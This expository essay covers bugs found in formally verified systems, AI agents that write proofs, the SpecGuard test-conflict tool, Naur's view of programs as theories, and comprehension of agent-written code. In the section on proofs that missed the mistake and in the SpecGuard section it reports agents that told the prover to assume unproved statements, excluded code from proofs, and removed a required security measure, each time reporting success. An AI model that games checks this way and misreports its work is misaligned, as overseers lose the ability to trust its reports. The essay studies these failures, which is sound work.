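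Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and the disk. One Verdi server treated a single network read as a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived. Verdi also erased its old saved data before the new copy was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Another crash occurred in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified function. The function ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof did not cover memory use.

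Three bugs were in the verification tools. Two of these could make IronFleet's tools accept incorrect programs.

The other two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's code made sure that a request sent twice took effect only once, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the safeguard by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and didn't consider the safeguard part of the guarantee, though a bank using the system might have assumed it was. The second bug was in a sample program in Chapar, which was supposed to check that a photo existed whenever a post announced it. The program checked the post again instead, so the check could never fail.

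In more than eight months, the researchers found no bugs in how the three systems carried out their protocols, the complicated rules servers follow to agree on the data. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs. The proofs seem to have worked very well for the parts they covered. The parts with bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code.

### Random programs for C compilers

Compilers had shown a similar pattern a few years earlier. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran each version and compared the output. If one version's output differed from the rest, its compiler was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

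One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Six of the bugs that made it produce wrong code were in its front end, which the proof did not yet cover. One of them made a compiled program treat −1 as larger than 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The proof was correct for the processor as described, but real PowerPC chips have the limit.

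"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports that about six years of processor time spent testing CompCert revealed no wrong-code bugs in its verified middle stages. Testing had found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler tested. The random test programs did not use strings or floating-point numbers, so the result is strong evidence only for the features they did use.

### Agents that write proofs

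Proofs used to take too much work for most software. According to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), the engineers who verified seL4, an operating system kernel, spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the code. Several of the language models tested in the post proved a four-part theorem about part of a decompression program in about 20 minutes.

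In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models received a formal specification and had to write a program with a proof. They succeeded on 82.2 percent of the problems in Dafny, but only 26.8 percent in Lean. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.7 percent on a different set of Dafny problems. Models can also write larger verified programs. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that produced verified data stores for all seven of its specifications, at an average of 6.9 hours and $106 each. Ordinary coding agents succeeded on two.

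*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes the largest of these projects, which used agents to verify xv6, a small human-written operating system. The work took 102 days and exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, and one bug in the official processor model that the proof relied on.

Their main theorem covers what a user can see on the screen. If the user types `echo hello world`, for example, the system may print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point this out and note that running xv6 shows that it does print something.

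Ten agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, and proved theorems about it. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) puts the effort at about 660 agent sessions over two months. One main theorem guarantees that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A library that left files at full size would also satisfy this theorem.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes 105 million fuzzing runs on lean-zip. They revealed no memory faults in the verified code but led to the discovery of two bugs elsewhere. The part that opens archives, which had no proofs, crashed on a 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on.

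### Proofs that missed the mistake

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports on about 78,000 lines of security software, nearly all written by agents, in a language designed for verification. The tools proved all 49,280 required statements. For one encryption method, Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agents, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer doing similar work by hand. Philipp acknowledges that this is a single comparison.

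For most of the software, the proofs ruled out only errors such as reading past the end of a list. They did not show that the code computed the right results. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote logins, an agent swapped two values in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded, and so did the opening exchange with another program, but the first encrypted message failed. Nobody had specified the order of the values. Philipp found the mistake by connecting the code to OpenSSH, a widely used program that follows the same standard.

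The agents also cheated on proofs, much as others had cheated on tests. When one agent couldn't prove some statements, it added commands telling the tool to assume them, then reported success. Human review caught this, and Philipp forbade it. The agent then began excluding code from the proof. Philipp couldn't ban this outright, because some code, such as code for network access, has to stay outside the proof.

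Philipp's agents could follow published standards, but most bug reports are much vaguer. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and tried them with Claude Opus 4.8. Without a specification, Claude's fixes passed the hidden tests on 85.0 percent of the tasks. Only 58.2 percent also survived an audit in which models looked for a test that the developers' fix passed and Claude's failed. Some of these tests may have checked behavior that nobody asked for, so some of the rejected fixes may have been correct.

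With a correct specification, Claude solved about 95 percent of the tasks. Part of the gain came from knowing which functions to change, which alone raised the figure to 88.2 percent. The specifications also drew on the developers' fixes and the hidden tests, so they contained decisions that the bug reports may have left open.

When Claude had to write its own specification first, it did no better than without one. Only 56 percent of its specifications passed an audit. Most of the rest described some functions correctly but left out other behavior that the task required. Claude could then prove that its program met the specification without having fixed the bug.

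### SpecGuard: proving that the tests are wrong

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), which is unrelated to SpecGuardBench, uses proof more narrowly, to find tests that contradict a task's description before an agent starts work. In one of its examples, an agent given an altered test removed a security measure that the task required it to keep, then reported that all tests passed.

Suppose a test for the online shop's discount wrongly expects 109 instead of 108. SpecGuard would handle this in four steps:

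1. One agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean that can run as a program. It gives 108 for this order.
2. A second agent translates the test into Lean, including the expected 109.
3. A third agent connects the two, so that the order in the test becomes an input to the specification.
4. Lean checks a proof that the specification's answer fails the test. Any program that follows the specification must then fail it too.

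The researchers altered the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks in this way. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard found 57.0 percent of the conflicts and proved most of them, 51.1 percent of the total. It wrongly cleared 8.1 percent of the tasks and was inconclusive on the rest. Claude Fable 5 found the most conflicts, 72.8 percent.

When GPT-5.6 Sol judged the tasks by reading them, without writing a specification, it wrongly cleared 39.8 percent of the conflicted ones. It never answered "inconclusive", so it flagged the remaining 60 percent or so, slightly more than SpecGuard did with the same model. SpecGuard's advantage is that it usually doesn't clear a task when it can't decide. A team that held back both the tasks SpecGuard flagged and those it found inconclusive would stop about 92 percent of the conflicted tasks, along with roughly 24 percent of the sound ones.

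The proof doesn't seem to help find conflicts. An alternative version wrote the specification in Python and ran the tests against it. When this version and the Lean version could both compare the original and altered tests, each found about 74 percent of the conflicts, at almost the same cost. The Lean proof lets other people confirm that the formal specification and the formal test disagree, without trusting the model. They still have to check that the formal versions match the originals. In a manual audit of 60 proven conflicts, the formal versions matched the originals in 52.

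SpecGuard did less well on 22 real conflicts from GitHub projects. It found nine, eight of them with a proof, and was inconclusive on twelve.

### What people still have to read

People have to read the specification, including any definitions it uses, and the assumptions, but nobody needs to read the proofs. The proof for xv6 has about 1.6 million lines, some 240 times as many as the operating system, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich leave checking it to the Rocq proof assistant.

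A specification can be far shorter than the code. In lean-zip, the theorem about compressing and decompressing data is four lines long. The theorem in ImperialViolet's experiment is about a dozen lines of dense symbols, which the blogger restates in four plain sentences. Most programmers could follow those sentences, but only someone who reads Lean can confirm that they match the symbols.

For everyday changes, the specification may be longer than the code. The median fix in SWE-bench Verified adds four lines and removes two. SpecGuard's specification for one of these tasks, about encoding international domain names, took roughly 190 lines because it had to define the encoding algorithm, which Python programmers can call from a library. A formal rule for the shop's discount would look almost the same as the code, so reading the rule instead would save no effort.

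Errors in specifications can also last for years, as *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found in some verified C code. Some checks always passed because the program could never reach them. Fonseca and colleagues recommend deliberately breaking a program to see whether it still passes verification, which is mutation testing applied to the specification. This can reveal a missing requirement like IronFleet's, but only if the program already meets that requirement.

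Verification also assumes that the proof checker is correct. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe a flaw, fixed on 28 July, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, true or false. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a different problem, in which Lean's logic and its compiled code gave different answers for the same piece of text. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

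That false proof worked only because it relied on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem, and for this proof the list included an extra entry for the compiler. A reader who knew what the entry meant could have spotted the problem without reading the proof. But the list covers only assumptions made within Lean, so it would not have revealed the runtime bug that affected lean-zip.

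## Naur's two compiler teams: what programmers know beyond the code

Tests and proofs cover what a program does now, but most programs also have to change. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that changing a program well takes knowledge that neither its code nor its documentation can fully convey. He called this knowledge a theory and considered it the main product of programming.

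### One compiler, two teams

In Naur's main example, one team, group A, had written a compiler that worked very well. A second team, group B, wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language and run it on a different computer. Group A gave them the annotated code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

Group B planned how to add the new language features and sent its plans to group A for review. In several major cases, group B made no use of the compiler's existing facilities, which the documentation described at length. Instead, it proposed patches to the compiler's structure that, in Naur's words, "effectively destroyed its power and simplicity". Members of group A spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design.

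Naur doesn't describe the features, so this example is invented. Suppose the old language can repeat an instruction while a condition is true, and the new one can also repeat it until a condition becomes true. A programmer who knows the compiler might convert "until the tank is full" into "while the tank is not full" in one place and change nothing else. Another programmer might write separate code for "until" in every stage of the compiler. The compiled programs would behave identically, so tests of their behavior would give the same results for both designs.

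With group A's help, group B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers later took it over without that help. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but many kinds of additions had made it useless.

Naur's second example is a system for monitoring factories, with about 200,000 lines of code in each installation. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help. The programmers who ran individual installations had documentation and full guidance, but they regularly got into difficulties that the first group could easily clear up.

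These are anecdotes, some of them second-hand, and group B may have been less skilled. Still, the compiler case suggests that motivated programmers can have an explanation in front of them and not notice when it applies. It doesn't prove that such knowledge can't be written down, because the facilities group B overlooked were in the documentation.

### The argument and its weakest premise

Naur's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

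1. The programmers who build a program acquire a theory of it. They can explain how each part relates to the world, justify why it is the way it is, and work out how to meet a new demand.
2. Nobody can write this theory down completely.
3. Changing a program well requires the theory.
4. So a program stays in good condition only while people who have its theory control the changes.

Naur took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For Ryle, a person with a theory can do something well and can also explain it, argue about it and answer questions about it.

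The "until" example supports the third premise, because many changes can produce the same behavior while only some of them fit the design. The decay of Naur's compiler resembles the results in SlopCodeBench, where agents repeatedly extended their own programs and a growing share of the complexity ended up in tangled functions. But a change that fits the design poorly matters less in a program that rarely changes.

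The second premise is easier to attack. Naur argues that a programmer has to see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and that no list of criteria can capture this resemblance, any more than it can capture the resemblance between two faces or two tunes. Computers now recognize both faces and tunes, and they learned to do so from examples instead of written criteria. His argument therefore gives us reason to doubt that documents are enough, but no reason to think that only people can hold a theory.

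*Knowledge as Code* (2026) reverses Naur's position. Coding agents remember nothing between sessions, so the theory has to be stored outside them, mainly in the code, where people can inspect and run it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) presents the view that well-written natural language can convey the theory very effectively. An agent begins each session much as group B began, with code and documents. Unlike group B, it can reread a lot of this material before every change, but it still has to notice which parts apply.

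Naur also claims that rebuilding a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He then calls it "at best costly", which implies that it can be done, and recommends discarding the code and starting again. HumanLayer did that with its unread code. Lattner's review of the Claude C compiler is evidence against the strict version of the claim, since he worked out the compiler's design and weaknesses from its code and history, though he had decades of experience with compilers.

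### What reviewers look for and what they find

Code review can spread a theory from the author of a change to colleagues. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird reported how this worked at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 employees, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject.

Forty-four percent of the programmers named finding defects as a top reason for reviewing code, and 39 percent named improving the code's style and readability. Only 8 percent ranked sharing knowledge first, and 9 percent ranked keeping the team aware of changes first. Yet all but one of the people interviewed brought up learning, although the researchers hadn't planned to ask about it.

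Only 14 percent of the comments were about defects. Most of those pointed out simple slips in logic, such as an unusual case the author had overlooked, and just five of the 570 comments concerned security. Comments about improving the code made up 29 percent. The next largest group was questions and answers about what a change did and why. Twelve comments explicitly passed on knowledge, for example by pointing the author to a document, but reviewers can also learn from a change without writing anything.

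These counts don't show how many defects the reviewers missed. They may also understate how many the reviewers found, because the researchers sampled only discussions with at least two comments. If a reviewer pointed out a bug and the author fixed it without replying, the sample left it out. Bacchelli and Bird nevertheless warn that relying on review for quality assurance may be a mistake.

The programmers said that finding defects takes more understanding than anything else reviewers do. Ninety-one percent said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82 percent said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper. This is a problem for teams that review only risky changes, because reviewers who skip the low-risk ones may no longer know the code well enough to judge the rest.

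### How many planted faults people catch

Planting faults is a better way to measure what readers miss. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program by hand and another with a chatbot, and only read the task description for a third. The researchers then planted four faults in each of the first two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, for example by changing a plus to a minus. Participants had to find the faults by reading the code.

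| Code | Faults found | Average time | Share of marked faults that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

Developers who merge an agent's change without reading it will find the code unfamiliar when they return to it, so the last row is the closest to their situation. Participants in that row missed a third of the faults, although the programs were short and they knew there was something to find. Ordinary reviewers don't know whether there is anything to find, and they often have much more to read.

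Some of the advantage of handwritten code came from memory. Participants said they noticed 59 percent of the faults they found in their handwritten code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 percent of those they found in the code written with the chatbot. Memory of exact lines probably fades faster than an understanding of how the code works.

The chatbot also cut the average time spent writing the code from almost 25 minutes to 14 and a half, while searching for faults afterward took only 30 seconds longer. At that rate, a developer would have to return to the code about twenty times to lose the ten minutes saved. Three participants who saw little difference on tasks this small expected a bigger difference on larger ones. Ten admitted checking the generated code only superficially, and one described this approach as "tests pass, zap, done".

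### Seemann's comparison with human-run development

Seemann cites research suggesting that code review is one of the more effective ways to catch bugs, but he doesn't think its record justifies demanding perfection from agents. He compares them to self-driving cars, which only have to be better than human drivers. He sees no inherent barrier to software development without human readers reaching that point, though he doesn't say it has.

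This is a fair standard, and the results from Microsoft and from Oertel's experiment support his low opinion of reading as a safeguard. But an imperfect check can still be worth keeping if it catches faults that the other checks miss. If tests catch 80 of 100 faults and a reader catches half of the remaining 20, then 10 faults reach users instead of 20. If the reader finds only faults that the tests also catch, reading adds nothing. METR's study of SWE-bench suggests that reading does add something, since maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the tests.

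The comparison should also include how long repairs take. In an invented example, a team that reads its code has ten outages a year, each lasting an hour. Another team doesn't read its code and has only six outages, but takes three hours to fix each one, so its users lose 18 hours a year, compared with 10 for the first team's users. StrongDM has not published the number of outages or the repair times for its software.

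### Asking an agent to explain the code

Some developers expect to avoid slow repairs by asking an agent to explain the code when needed. This works best when they can check the explanation, which is easier for some tasks than others.

During an outage, engineers can often test an agent's diagnosis. If the agent attributes the fault to a particular setting, they can change that setting on a test system and see whether the fault disappears. A wrong diagnosis prolongs the outage, but engineers can tell it was wrong when the fault remains.

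In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Florian Herrengt describes a less successful attempt, sketched as a typical scene rather than a documented incident. A team is trying for the fourth time to fix a strange bug. The programmer who worked on the feature doesn't know where its data comes from and asks Claude, and neither the programmer nor the colleague watching can tell whether the answer is true. In a real case, the two could find the source of the data by tracing a single request through the program. They wouldn't need to know the code already, but they would need a rough idea of what to trace.

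Agents may already be better than most reviewers at reading code for security risks. One senior developer at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that he had seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems. Bun's team relied on Claude for 11 rounds of security review. But a wrong explanation is more dangerous when judging a security risk than during an outage, because nothing may fail until an attacker finds the vulnerability.

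Whether a program has a security hole can also depend on facts outside the code. Suppose an agent correctly explains that a clinic's program lets receptionists open doctors' notes. This is a serious fault if the notes are for doctors only, but not if the receptionists type them up. Somebody has to know how the clinic works, as Naur's first premise suggests, but that person doesn't have to know the code, so an accurate explanation would help a great deal.

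People who decide what to build next have often never read the code. They depend on programmers to tell them when a small request will take a lot of work, or when the program can nearly do it already. Suppose the online shop wants a student discount, and its code can already give discounts to any group, though the shop uses this only for staff. An agent will probably find the existing system if the manager asks whether anything similar exists, but if the manager just asks for a student discount, the agent may write a separate system, much as group B planned to do. A programmer who knew the shop's code would mention the existing system without being asked.

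### Cognitive debt

In *cognitive debt* (February 2026), Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, applies Naur's ideas to teams that use agents. She describes a student team in one of her courses that, by the seventh or eighth week of building a product, couldn't make even simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

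She doesn't say that agents had written the code, and haste alone may have caused the problem. A week later, in *cognitive debt revisited*, Storey (2026) defined cognitive debt as the growing gap between a system's structure and its team's shared understanding of how and why it works. Several programmers told similar stories of getting lost in their own projects.

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) distinguishes this lack of understanding from technical debt, the shortcuts in code that make it harder to change, and from intent debt, a missing record of what a system is for. The three can make one another worse. Developers who don't understand a system tend to make poor changes, and messy code is harder to understand.

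Storey suggests that teams could require at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before release, and record what it does and why they made it. Michael Würsch and others objected that cognitive debt is just poor engineering discipline, and that clear specifications, thorough tests and rigorous reviews should prevent it. Storey agrees in principle, but argues that AI makes adding code so easy that even disciplined teams have to hold themselves back. She bases this on observation and what programmers told her, not on measurements.

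Managers in Undo's survey estimated that engineers don't fully understand 35 percent of AI-generated code. There is no comparable figure from before coding agents, when engineers also worked with plenty of code they didn't fully understand. Stokel-Walker reports that 79 percent of the leaders surveyed said their release cycles were no faster than before AI. The time engineers now spend debugging and learning the code could explain this, but so could slow approvals or other delays unrelated to understanding.

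### Trials of how well people know code an agent wrote

Controlled trials give better evidence than surveys, though they cover much smaller programs. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game based on tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited the code, while the other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so its members had to write or adapt the code themselves.

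The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Then everyone had to add features to their game using only the chatbot, and the two groups did about equally well. According to the researchers' analysis, the agent users had better code to start from but understood it less, and these effects roughly canceled out.

The agent users were worse at remembering what their code contained, recognizing pieces of it and stating what a piece was for. The groups did not clearly differ on questions about how an edit would change the website. Those questions come closest to testing the knowledge Naur thought programmers need to make changes, but the researchers suspect the questions were too easy.

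In the same trial, students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78 percent on the questions, compared with 62 percent for those who let edits through automatically. The students who reviewed each file already knew more about web programming, but still scored below the chatbot group's average. A team that goes back to reading its agents' code may therefore still know it less well than if people had written it.

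Asking for explanations didn't seem to help much either. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64 percent, the lowest average among the four ways of using it. Six students is a very small sample, and they may have asked because they were already confused.

Oertel and colleagues report that earlier trials had mixed results. In one, 52 developers learned an unfamiliar Python library, and those with AI help scored lower on a quiz afterward, especially if they had left the coding to the AI. In another, 15 people completed more work in an existing program with GitHub Copilot but didn't understand the program any better. A third, with 21 people, found no major difference overall, though some participants did well only while they had AI help. These short trials measured what people knew soon after a task, whereas HumanLayer ran into trouble after leaving code unread for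 three months.

### Who answers for unread code

Seemann asks readers to imagine that automated development produces fewer defects than any human team, but still some. Most would be harmless or easy to fix, but a few could be as serious as the fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients fatal overdoses in the 1980s. He then imagines a developer in court who blames an LLM for a bug. The judge replies that the developer approved the release and can be sentenced, whereas an LLM can't be sent to prison.

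Seemann's real example is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which individual developers faced punishment. The cars' software recognized official emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. An American court sent one of the company's engineers to prison in 2017, but he had pleaded guilty to conspiracy. The case shows that courts can hold individual engineers responsible for software, but not how they would treat someone who approved a faulty release after relying on tests in good faith.

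Seemann expects people to take that risk anyway. In June 2026, the Danish traffic authority approved Tesla's self-driving system on the condition that the driver remains responsible. A driver can at least watch for danger and brake, but someone who approves unread code gets no such warning unless a staged rollout shows the fault while few people are using the new version.

Other people who work in software have similar concerns. Oertel and colleagues cite a focus group of 22 people who saw cognitive debt as a risk to organizations, which accept responsibility for parts of a system they don't fully understand. In an April talk, Storey cited a study of product managers with the phrase "Accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors" in its title.

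Managers have long taken responsibility for releases whose code they hadn't read, relying on programmers who had. If nobody has read the code, the person who approves it can still explain who decided the expected results, which tests ran and how quickly the team could withdraw the release. But if a patient's lawyer asks why the program selected a particular dose, somebody will have to study the code, or ask an agent and find a way to check its answer.
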